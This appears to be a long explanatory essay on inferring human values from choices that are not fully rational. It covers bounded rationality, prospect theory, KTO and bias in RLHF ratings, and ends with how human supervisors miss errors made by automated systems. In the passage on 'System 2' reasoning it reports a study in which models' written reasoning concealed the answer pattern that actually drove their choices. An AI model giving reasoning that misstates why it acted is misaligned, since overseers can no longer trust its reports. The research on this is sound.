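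Experiments can test smaller versions of the idea, though they can't give anyone unlimited time. Researchers could give people the same arguments in different random orders, let them think for a week, and see whether their answers converge. If they didn't, an AI system could treat the question as unsettled. Irving and Askell recommend that in such cases the system choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or wait for people to deliberate further. Waiting is safe only when delay does little harm, which a doctor or a driver can't always assume.

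### "System 1" and "System 2" in language models

AI researchers often call a language model's immediate answer "System 1" and the longer reasoning that some models write before answering "System 2". Developers don't need psychology to test whether longer reasoning improves answers, because they can run the same model with and without it and compare the scores.

A model's immediate answers and written reasoning correspond only loosely to fast and slow thinking in people, because the model usually produces both with the same network, one piece of text at a time. The written steps resemble working memory in that they hold intermediate results the model can use later, but correct answers don't always require them. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem to OpenAI's models. Earlier models often gave the tempting wrong answer, while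 ChatGPT usually answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped it from writing out its steps. Bago and De Neys had already found that some people also solve such problems without deliberating.

The labels mislead when someone infers that a model with "System 2" must be more rational or easier to trust. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to assume that even people's Type 2 thinking always gives the right answer. A model's written steps also don't necessarily reveal why it gave an answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

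## Can an AI infer what people value from choices that are not fully rational?

Nobody has unlimited time to reflect, so AI systems mostly have to learn what people want from the choices they make. Some of those choices are mistakes, and a system that corrects them needs a way to tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

Researchers usually model how people turn values into choices, then use the model to infer people's values from the choices they make. The inferred values depend on which biases the researchers include in the model, and psychologists still dispute several of them.

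### Bounded rationality

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon argued that people can't behave like the ideal decision-maker of economic theory, who considers every option and picks the best. Their rationality is bounded by limited information, time and computing power. Simon thought that people often "satisfice", which means they search only until they find an option that is good enough.

Resource-rational analysis, which Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and others have developed since about 2015, gives this idea a mathematical form. It assumes that people use the mental strategy with the best results after subtracting the cost of thinking:

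net value of a strategy = expected quality of the decision − cost of time and effort.

Suppose someone decides in advance how many flats to view, then rents the best one. If a flat's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best of n flats has an expected quality of 100n/(n + 1). If each viewing is as bad for them as losing 2 points of quality, the best plan is to view six flats, for a net value of 85.7 − 12 = 73.7. If each viewing is as bad as losing 10 points, the best plan is to view only two. An observer who ignored the burden of viewing might wrongly conclude that the person who viewed two flats didn't care much where they lived.

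Bounded rationality is a framework, not an experimental effect, so none of the five verdicts applies to it. Researchers could explain almost any behaviour by making suitable assumptions about the time and effort that thinking takes, so the framework gains support only when it correctly predicts something new. Lieder and colleagues tested one such prediction in 2018. If people start from an anchor and adjust their estimate until further thought isn't worthwhile, they should adjust more when the penalty for errors is higher and less when the penalty for taking time is higher. Their participants did both. A failed replication would count against this explanation of anchoring, but not against the broader idea that people limit how much they think to what seems worthwhile.

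### Working backwards from choices

The most common model of imperfect choice assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference is large. Researchers call it the noisy-choice or Boltzmann model. If options A and B have values v(A) and v(B), then

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v(A) − v(B)))).

The number β represents how rational a person's choices are. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and a person with a very high β almost always picks the better option. Developers use this formula when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They typically use the same β for every rater and every comparison, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

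To infer values from choices, we rearrange the formula:

v(A) − v(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β.

If someone chooses A 73% of the time, ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, and the inferred difference depends entirely on the assumed β.

| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| −1 | −1, so the person really prefers B |

A mistake about β does little harm if both the assumed and true β are positive and the same for every choice, because the mistake scales all the inferred values equally. It matters when people judge some things more reliably than others. Suppose raters choose a polite answer over a rude one 88% of the time, and an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 73% of the time. With a β of 1 for both, politeness is worth 2 and accuracy is worth 1, so a system that can't provide both should give up accuracy. But if accuracy is hard to check and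 the raters' β for it is really 0.25, accuracy is worth 4, and the system should give up politeness.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that some kinds of irrationality make values easier to infer, if the system models the irrationality correctly. A perfectly rational person always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or far better, so their choices reveal only the order of their preferences.

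Systematic errors cause more trouble than random ones. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. If that person smokes on 95 of 100 occasions, the noisy-choice model with a β of 1 estimates the utility of smoking to be ln 19, or about 2.9, higher than that of not smoking. Another year of similar observations would only make that estimate more certain.

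### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

An AI system might try to learn a person's biases and values at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both. They represent a person as a reward function, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all the system observes.

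Suppose that someone always picks an apple over a cake. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The person wants the apple and chooses rationally.
- The person wants the cake but always does the opposite of what they want.
- The person has no preference and takes apples automatically.

Any set of values, written as a reward function, is compatible with any behaviour. Some planner always combines with the reward function to produce that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function. More observation doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. The possible harm is also large, because whatever the system does, it falls short of the best outcome under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

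Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that can generate it. A program for "wants the cake and does the opposite" is hardly longer than one for "wants the apple and chooses rationally", because it only has to reverse both the values and the planner. Explanations in which people have no values, or in which everything they do is exactly what they want, are among the simplest, because a program can construct them directly from the behaviour.

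A realistic explanation has to include many details, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a particular person will pay for chocolate or wine. It is therefore probably longer, and a preference for simplicity would then lead the system to an explanation that nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but leave this as a conjecture, because defining a "reasonable" explanation precisely would probably solve the original problem. Their results on simplicity also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

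One objection is that people infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a sensible value or a mistake. On this view, an AI system can learn people's values if somebody gives it such assumptions.

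An AI system could ask people what they want, but it would have to assume that they mostly mean what they say, because answers are also behaviour. It could instead assume that people are nearly rational and use the data to correct the details, or learn typical biases from tasks where people's goals are already known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried these last two approaches in simulations in 2019. Resource-rational analysis might also help by explaining biases as efficient strategies for the environments in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals match what evolution selected for.

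A language model may already have learned many normative assumptions from human writing, which is full of remarks about what people really wanted and why they failed to get it. This could make the problem much easier in practice. The theorem would still hold, because the model would be using other people's interpretations of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

In 2023, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that a small error in the model of human choice can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values. They also identified conditions under which the error in the inferred values stays proportional to the error in the model. The model therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the biases that researchers build into it are worth checking.

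### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known model of how people choose between risky options. It proposes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their current wealth. In a 1992 version, a typical person values a gain or loss of x dollars as follows:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88.

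Because the exponent is less than 1, the difference between $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. By this formula, gaining $100 is worth about 57.5 and losing $100 is worth about −129.5. The person would refuse a coin flip that could lose them $100 unless it could also win them at least $251. In the full theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities.

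In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the 20 questions from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original samples had 64 to 141 people. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that had supported prospect theory. About 77% of the effects in individual countries were smaller than the originals. The reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they could gain and seek it when they could lose, was the weakest. The verdict on the 1979 choice patterns is "held up but smaller".

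Those patterns describe populations, but a system that serves one person needs to know how that person chooses. The numbers in the formula also depend on the experiment. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, leaving out loss aversion. The averages fitted prospect theory, but the method of asking people about risk predicted the estimates better than any other feature of the studies. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea, in which people responded to complicated problems that involved no risk much as they usually respond to probabilities. If that result holds, some of what looks like an attitude to risk may be a way of coping with a difficult calculation, as bounded rationality would suggest.

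### The same outcome in different words

Gain-loss framing is an even more direct problem for inference. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", only 22% chose it.

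The first Many Labs project repeated this experiment and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original 1.13. The verdict is "held up but smaller", though the effect is still large enough to matter.

With a β of 1, applying the noisy-choice formula to the original answers implies that the certain programme was better by 0.94 under the first wording and worse by 1.27 under the second. No values that depend only on how many people live or die can fit both results. An AI system that collected judgements under only one wording would learn a preference that the other wording reverses. Developers can detect the reversal, without knowing why it happens, by asking about the same outcomes with both wordings.

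### Do losses count for more than gains?

Loss aversion has become the most disputed part of prospect theory. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argued that the evidence does not support it as a general principle. For example, people might be reluctant to trade away something they own because they prefer to leave things as they are. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, agreed that loss aversion was less universal than most researchers believed. But they thought Gal and Rucker had underplayed some of the best evidence, including people's refusal of bets that are very favourable on average.

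Meta-analyses disagree about the size of loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses about 1.96 times as heavily as gains. An earlier analysis by Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart used far fewer studies and put the figure at 1.31, where 1 would mean no loss aversion.

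How researchers ask the question may explain part of this gap. Participants often see a list of 50-50 bets with the same possible gain but different possible losses, most of them smaller than the gain. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that on one such list, a person who answered at random would seem to weigh losses 3.47 times as heavily as gains. People may also compare the bets and accept only the best ones.

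Zeif and Yechiam first used an existing list of bets that paired a $6 gain with losses of up to $7. Only 22.8% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. In the next study, the losses ranged from $4 to $8 and appeared in random order, and 50.7% accepted the same bet. Across five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. Loss aversion was weak for losses averaging $40 (a coefficient of 1.16) and clearer at $100 (1.54). The bets were hypothetical, so participants may have taken more risk than they would with their own money.

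People also differ a great deal in how they weigh losses against gains. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total, with real payments. In one, 60% accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses money on average, compared with 28% of students at one university. Economists had expected about 30% in both groups. Only 39% of the Americans surveyed preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so a simple enjoyment of gambling doesn't explain the result. Chapman and colleagues concluded that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, and that earlier research had missed this partly because it relied on students.

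The verdict on loss aversion as a general human trait is "contested". A system that applied the textbook figure, which weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains, to everyone would misjudge a large share of its users.

Even an exact measure of how much weight a person gives to losses can't show whether that weight belongs to their reward function, which represents what they value, or to their planner, which turns those values into choices. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. A system that treats loss aversion as a bias might accept such bets on the person's behalf. If the person simply hates losing money, the system would be acting against their values.

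### Impatience and arbitrary prices

People can also contradict themselves over time. In the model that Evans and colleagues use, a reward that arrives after d days loses value according to the hyperbolic formula

value now = reward / (1 + kd),

where k is the strength of the person's impatience. With a k of 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, $100 is worth about 3.23 and $110 is worth about 3.44, so the person plans to wait. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind. Few people are this impatient, but the example shows how a preference can reverse without any new information. Economists call the extra weight that people give to immediate rewards present bias.

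In 2022, Ruggeri and colleagues tested five such inconsistencies, including present bias, with 13,629 people in 61 countries, and found them at consistent rates across the sample. Other methods give weaker results when the reward is money. In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found little present bias in choices about payments, and more in choices about when to do tedious work. Money may be a poor test because people don't have to spend it the day they receive it. The verdict for money is "contested", and the evidence about effort comes mostly from smaller studies.

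People may even have no fixed values to infer, and instead construct their preferences when someone asks. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered 57% to 107% more than those with lower numbers. Both groups still agreed on sensible comparisons, such as paying more for the better of two wines.

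Later results have been mixed. Oscar Bergman and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2010 with Swedish students, though it was weaker among those with higher cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that it was very weak for ordinary products and absent for lotteries. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect in a large sample when people could see that the number was random. The verdict is "contested", although anchoring of factual estimates has held up. People probably know more about what they like than about facts such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, which may explain the difference.

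If prices are partly arbitrary but comparisons are more stable, AI developers have a reason to ask people which of two answers is better rather than to score each out of ten. This might not help when the options involve different kinds of value, such as privacy and convenience, that people have little practice comparing.

### Learning from someone who gives in to temptation

Evans and colleagues designed a model that infers people's preferences while allowing for present bias and false beliefs. In their example, two imaginary people walk through a grid of streets. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that allows only random errors explains neither path well. Their model can infer that both prefer the café when they plan ahead, that Alice failed to predict her own temptation,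 and that Beth foresaw hers.

In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Under a standard model, the person prefers doughnuts and the café visit is noise. The model with temptation gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. That figure depends on the model's prior probability of random behaviour.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the paths that Alice and Beth took. The participants rated giving in to temptation and avoiding temptation as the best explanations. This shows that the model can reproduce human judgements about a simple case, but not that those judgements are correct. Alice might really value doughnuts and only think she ought to want salad. Giving her plan priority over her impulse is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and most people seem to share it.

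The example depends less on the exact shape of the discounting curve than on the fact that some people make plans and then abandon them. The dispute about present bias for money therefore barely affects the example, although a real system would need reliable estimates of how strongly each person feels the temptation.

### Does KTO need prospect theory to be true?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method named after the creators of prospect theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) designed it to learn from labels that mark each output as desirable or undesirable. An earlier method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better.

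KTO starts with r, which measures how much more likely the model has become to produce an output than it was before this training. It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The value of an output is then

desirable: w₁ × S(β(r − z))

undesirable: w₂ × S(β(z − r)),

where S is the S-shaped logistic curve from the noisy-choice formula, and w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights. Training tries to raise these values, which makes desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

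KTO outperformed DPO in one comparison using the same starting model and data, scoring 53.5% on school mathematics problems to DPO's 40.0%. Changing KTO's formula usually made the results worse. Removing the reference point lowered the score on the same test by 4.0 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one that flattens only at the top lowered it by 11.0. Replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

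These results show that the shape of the curve matters, but they don't show that this is because it matches how people think. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the original power function with the logistic curve because it was easier to optimise, and left out prospect theory's treatment of probabilities. They also gave desirable and undesirable outputs a weight of 1 each by default, which removes loss aversion. When they doubled the weight on undesirable outputs, close to the textbook figure for human loss aversion, the reasoning score fell to 30.5% and the mathematics score to 47.0%. They generally recommend giving desirable outputs equal or slightly greater total weight, though they suggest the reverse for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

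One of the KTO paper's explanations for the method's success does not involve human psychology. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends, so examples that are very easy or very hard for the model have little effect on training. Some of the hard examples are mislabelled, and ignoring them helps. This would be true even if a machine had produced the labels. KTO could therefore work even if prospect theory were entirely wrong, so its good scores are not evidence for the theory.

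### Modelling the people who rate AI

Recent work tries to correct for biases in the ratings themselves. Horter and colleagues let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and the system then calculates

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D))),

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. Judgements that look biased receive a β close to 0 and have little influence.

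Suppose three raters choose a tempting wrong answer and one chooses the right answer. With a β of 1 for everyone, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the three suspect judgements have a β of 0.1 and the other has 0.9, the best fit puts the right answer ahead by about 1.7. The result can therefore go against the majority. This helps when the majority is wrong, but it is dangerous if the detector misclassifies an unpopular value as a bias.

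Horter and colleagues report that their method made models less likely to prefer biased answers, without harming performance on unrelated tasks. They tested it on questions designed to provoke known biases, including the conjunction fallacy, anchoring and the sunk cost effect. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred, usually three times out of four, so the tests don't show how often real raters make these errors or whether a detector would recognise them in ordinary conversations.

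For some biases, the detector consistently gave the opposite of the right answer. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing the detector's answers where necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why some outside information of this kind is needed, since choices alone can't show which answer is biased.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a different source of error, the psychological strain of the raters' working conditions. Suppose that rested raters choose the more emotional of two answers 50% of the time, and that strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If 30% of the ratings come from strained people, the overall figure will be

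0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions will only make the 56% estimate more precise. The calculation is sound, but the paper's predictions about real raters are untested. Testing them would require controlled experiments or records of raters' conditions, and companies could produce both.

A third approach changes the rating task to suit the model. In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could bring people's stated preferences closer to a chosen mathematical model by training people, rewording the question or showing them the quantities the model uses. Developers then don't have to guess which biases people have, but they gain more influence over what raters say they prefer.

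### Which arguments need the experiments?

The argument that behavioural data alone can't reveal people's values, however much of it there is, rests on a theorem. It would hold even if every bias in this literature failed to replicate, because even perfectly rational people's behaviour couldn't prove that they were rational. The further claim that favouring simpler explanations leads towards the wrong one rests partly on a conjecture. Experiments on biases affect that claim only slightly, by showing how much detail a realistic explanation needs.

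Proposals to correct for particular errors in people's choices depend on how well those errors have been measured. The evidence is strongest for framing effects and weakest for a fixed correction for loss aversion, because the size of loss aversion varies with the stakes, the method and the person. Even when an effect is well measured, someone has to decide that it is a mistake before a system can correct for it. Developers could leave that decision to the people concerned, by showing them the pattern in their own choices and asking whether they want the system to follow it.

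## Do people catch the errors of automated systems they supervise?

Even an AI system that has learned well what people want will sometimes be wrong, and many plans for using AI safely depend on a person noticing. Researchers began studying human supervisors during the Second World War. They have found several ways that supervisors miss errors, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Four ways to miss an error

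Norman Mackworth began studying sustained attention for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In an experiment he reported in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, once a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They noticed about 85% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% during the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and concluded that people often become worse at telling a signal from the background, not just more reluctant to report one.

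People also miss things simply because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked participants to search cluttered pictures for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that this effect almost vanished when people could correct their last answer, and argued that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted with harder images that resembled X-rayed luggage, even when people could correct their answers. The group also added mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer.

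Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a flight simulation in which participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch missed few failures, so complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do.

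Automation bias is closer to a faulty decision than to a lapse of attention. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some students in a simulated cockpit a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. Researchers call missing an event in this way an omission error, and acting on wrong advice a commission error. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

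None of these classic experiments seems to have had a large preregistered replication, so the strict verdict on each is "not tested". Researchers have found all four patterns repeatedly in other tasks, and the main doubt is how large the effects are.

Shorter shifts might improve vigilance and a lighter workload might reduce complacency, but neither would necessarily stop someone from following wrong advice after looking at it carefully. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which participants opened enough information to show that the computer was wrong but still made the error.

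### How often does wrong advice mislead people?

The most cited estimate comes from a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard. It began with 13,821 papers and kept 74, but only four were similar enough to pool. In these four, wrong computer advice made health professionals 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues without advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

This estimate rests on only four studies, dating from 1995 to 2009, which is too few to check for publication bias. Three tested computer readings of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and the fourth tested computerised drug orders. The cases were also hard. Participants made the error 42% of the time without advice and 54% of the time with wrong advice, so most of the errors made with wrong advice would probably have happened without it.

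A stricter measure counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. In four other studies in the review, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The same systems often did more good than harm. In one study, clinicians answered correctly 29% of the time before using the system and 50% afterwards, although they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

Some newer medical experiments have found much larger effects. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

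| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Comparing people given right advice with people given wrong advice mixes the benefit of the right advice with the harm of the wrong advice. A radiologist who would rate half of the mammograms correctly alone might reach 80% with good suggestions and fall to 20% with bad ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, has this problem. It gave 44 doctors in Pakistan optional advice from ChatGPT on six cases. Doctors whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. All of the doctors had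 completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which evidently did not make them immune to its errors, but no group worked without AI, so the size of the harm is unknown.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals, reports that wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below what it was without AI. The finding that wrong advice reduces accuracy appears to have held up, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

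Following wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and an AI system is right 95% of the time. If the doctor can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all. The doctor will then be right 95% of the time, which is good for patients, but will never catch the system's errors. Experiments in which people follow wrong advice can therefore show that oversight fails without showing that anyone is biased.

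### Do people trust machines more than colleagues?

If automation bias is a special deference to machines, people should correct a colleague's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a computer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work, a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which the fair score was 8, and others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The teachers then gave their own score.

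| Average distance from the fair score | "Colleague" gave the 5 | "AI system" gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Score too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label made teachers less likely to fully correct a harsh score. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the effect was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the human label. The label made no significant difference with lenient scores.

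A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by 3 points. On average, then, teachers corrected only about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one, regardless of who was said to have made it. The error they left was several times larger than the effect of the AI label. Anchoring, which has replicated very well, is a likely cause. But no group graded the work without first seeing a score, so some of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own views of what the work deserved.

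Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated algorithmic graders as less able than human ones, and gave those ratings only after choosing a score.

A study of military decisions found even less sign that people defer more to AI than to other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Cadets changed it in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. The other participants changed it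 in 12.1% and 11.1% of cases, and neither group's difference was significant.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. Among only the trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets may also have been better at the task, since they got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The difference in switching remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the two surveys were also three years apart.

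Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the calculation may include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The number of trials it uses is very close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts, in three studies with Dutch participants. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, participants in all three studies were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the third study, which used civil servants, they were less likely to. The verdict on the claim that people defer more to machines than to other people is "contested".

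### People also ignore good advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. That preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own.

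Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung helped reconcile these results in 2021. They produced aversion in one experiment and appreciation in another by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm. Participants preferred an "expert" person to a plain algorithm, but preferred a well-tested algorithm to an unknown person. Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are both "contested" as general human traits.

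People often give too little weight to what an accurate algorithm tells them. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) showed participants the probability that an AI system assigned to a statement being true. When the system was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They didn't mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

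In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two overlapped.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied 50 doctors and gave some of them access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

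Underweighting advice and being misled by it are compatible. Suppose that a fact-checker thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true, which is odds of 7 to 3. An AI system with independent information puts the chance at 10%, when either answer was equally likely beforehand. Its evidence should divide the odds by 9, giving

(7/3) / 9 ≈ 0.26, or a 21% chance that the statement is true.

If the fact-checker gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale), it divides the odds by only 3:

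(7/3) / 3 ≈ 0.78, or 44%.

The fact-checker has underreacted to the AI's advice but still changes the answer from true to false. If the AI is wrong in this case, an experimenter will record the change as automation bias.

The balance between trust in the system and confidence in oneself is the most useful predictor of which mistake people will make. In the studies Goddard reviewed, doctors were more likely to accept advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis, and experienced doctors were usually better at recognising bad advice. Time pressure and heavy workloads tend to increase reliance, although one study found that harder trials made people look more closely. People also tend to rely on the system more when its answer is hard to check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable,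 they have several things to do, and they are near the end of a shift.

A more accurate system may therefore have a less attentive supervisor, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. If a system makes errors in 5% of cases and its supervisor catches 70% of them, 1.5% of cases still go wrong. If the error rate falls to 1% and the supervisor becomes complacent and catches only 30% of errors, 0.7% of cases go wrong. Even if the supervisor caught none, the figure would be 1%.

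### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who is worse at the task than the AI will often also be worse at judging when to overrule it.

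In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies and argued that most gave people no chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with a median of 30 trials, and gave people no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

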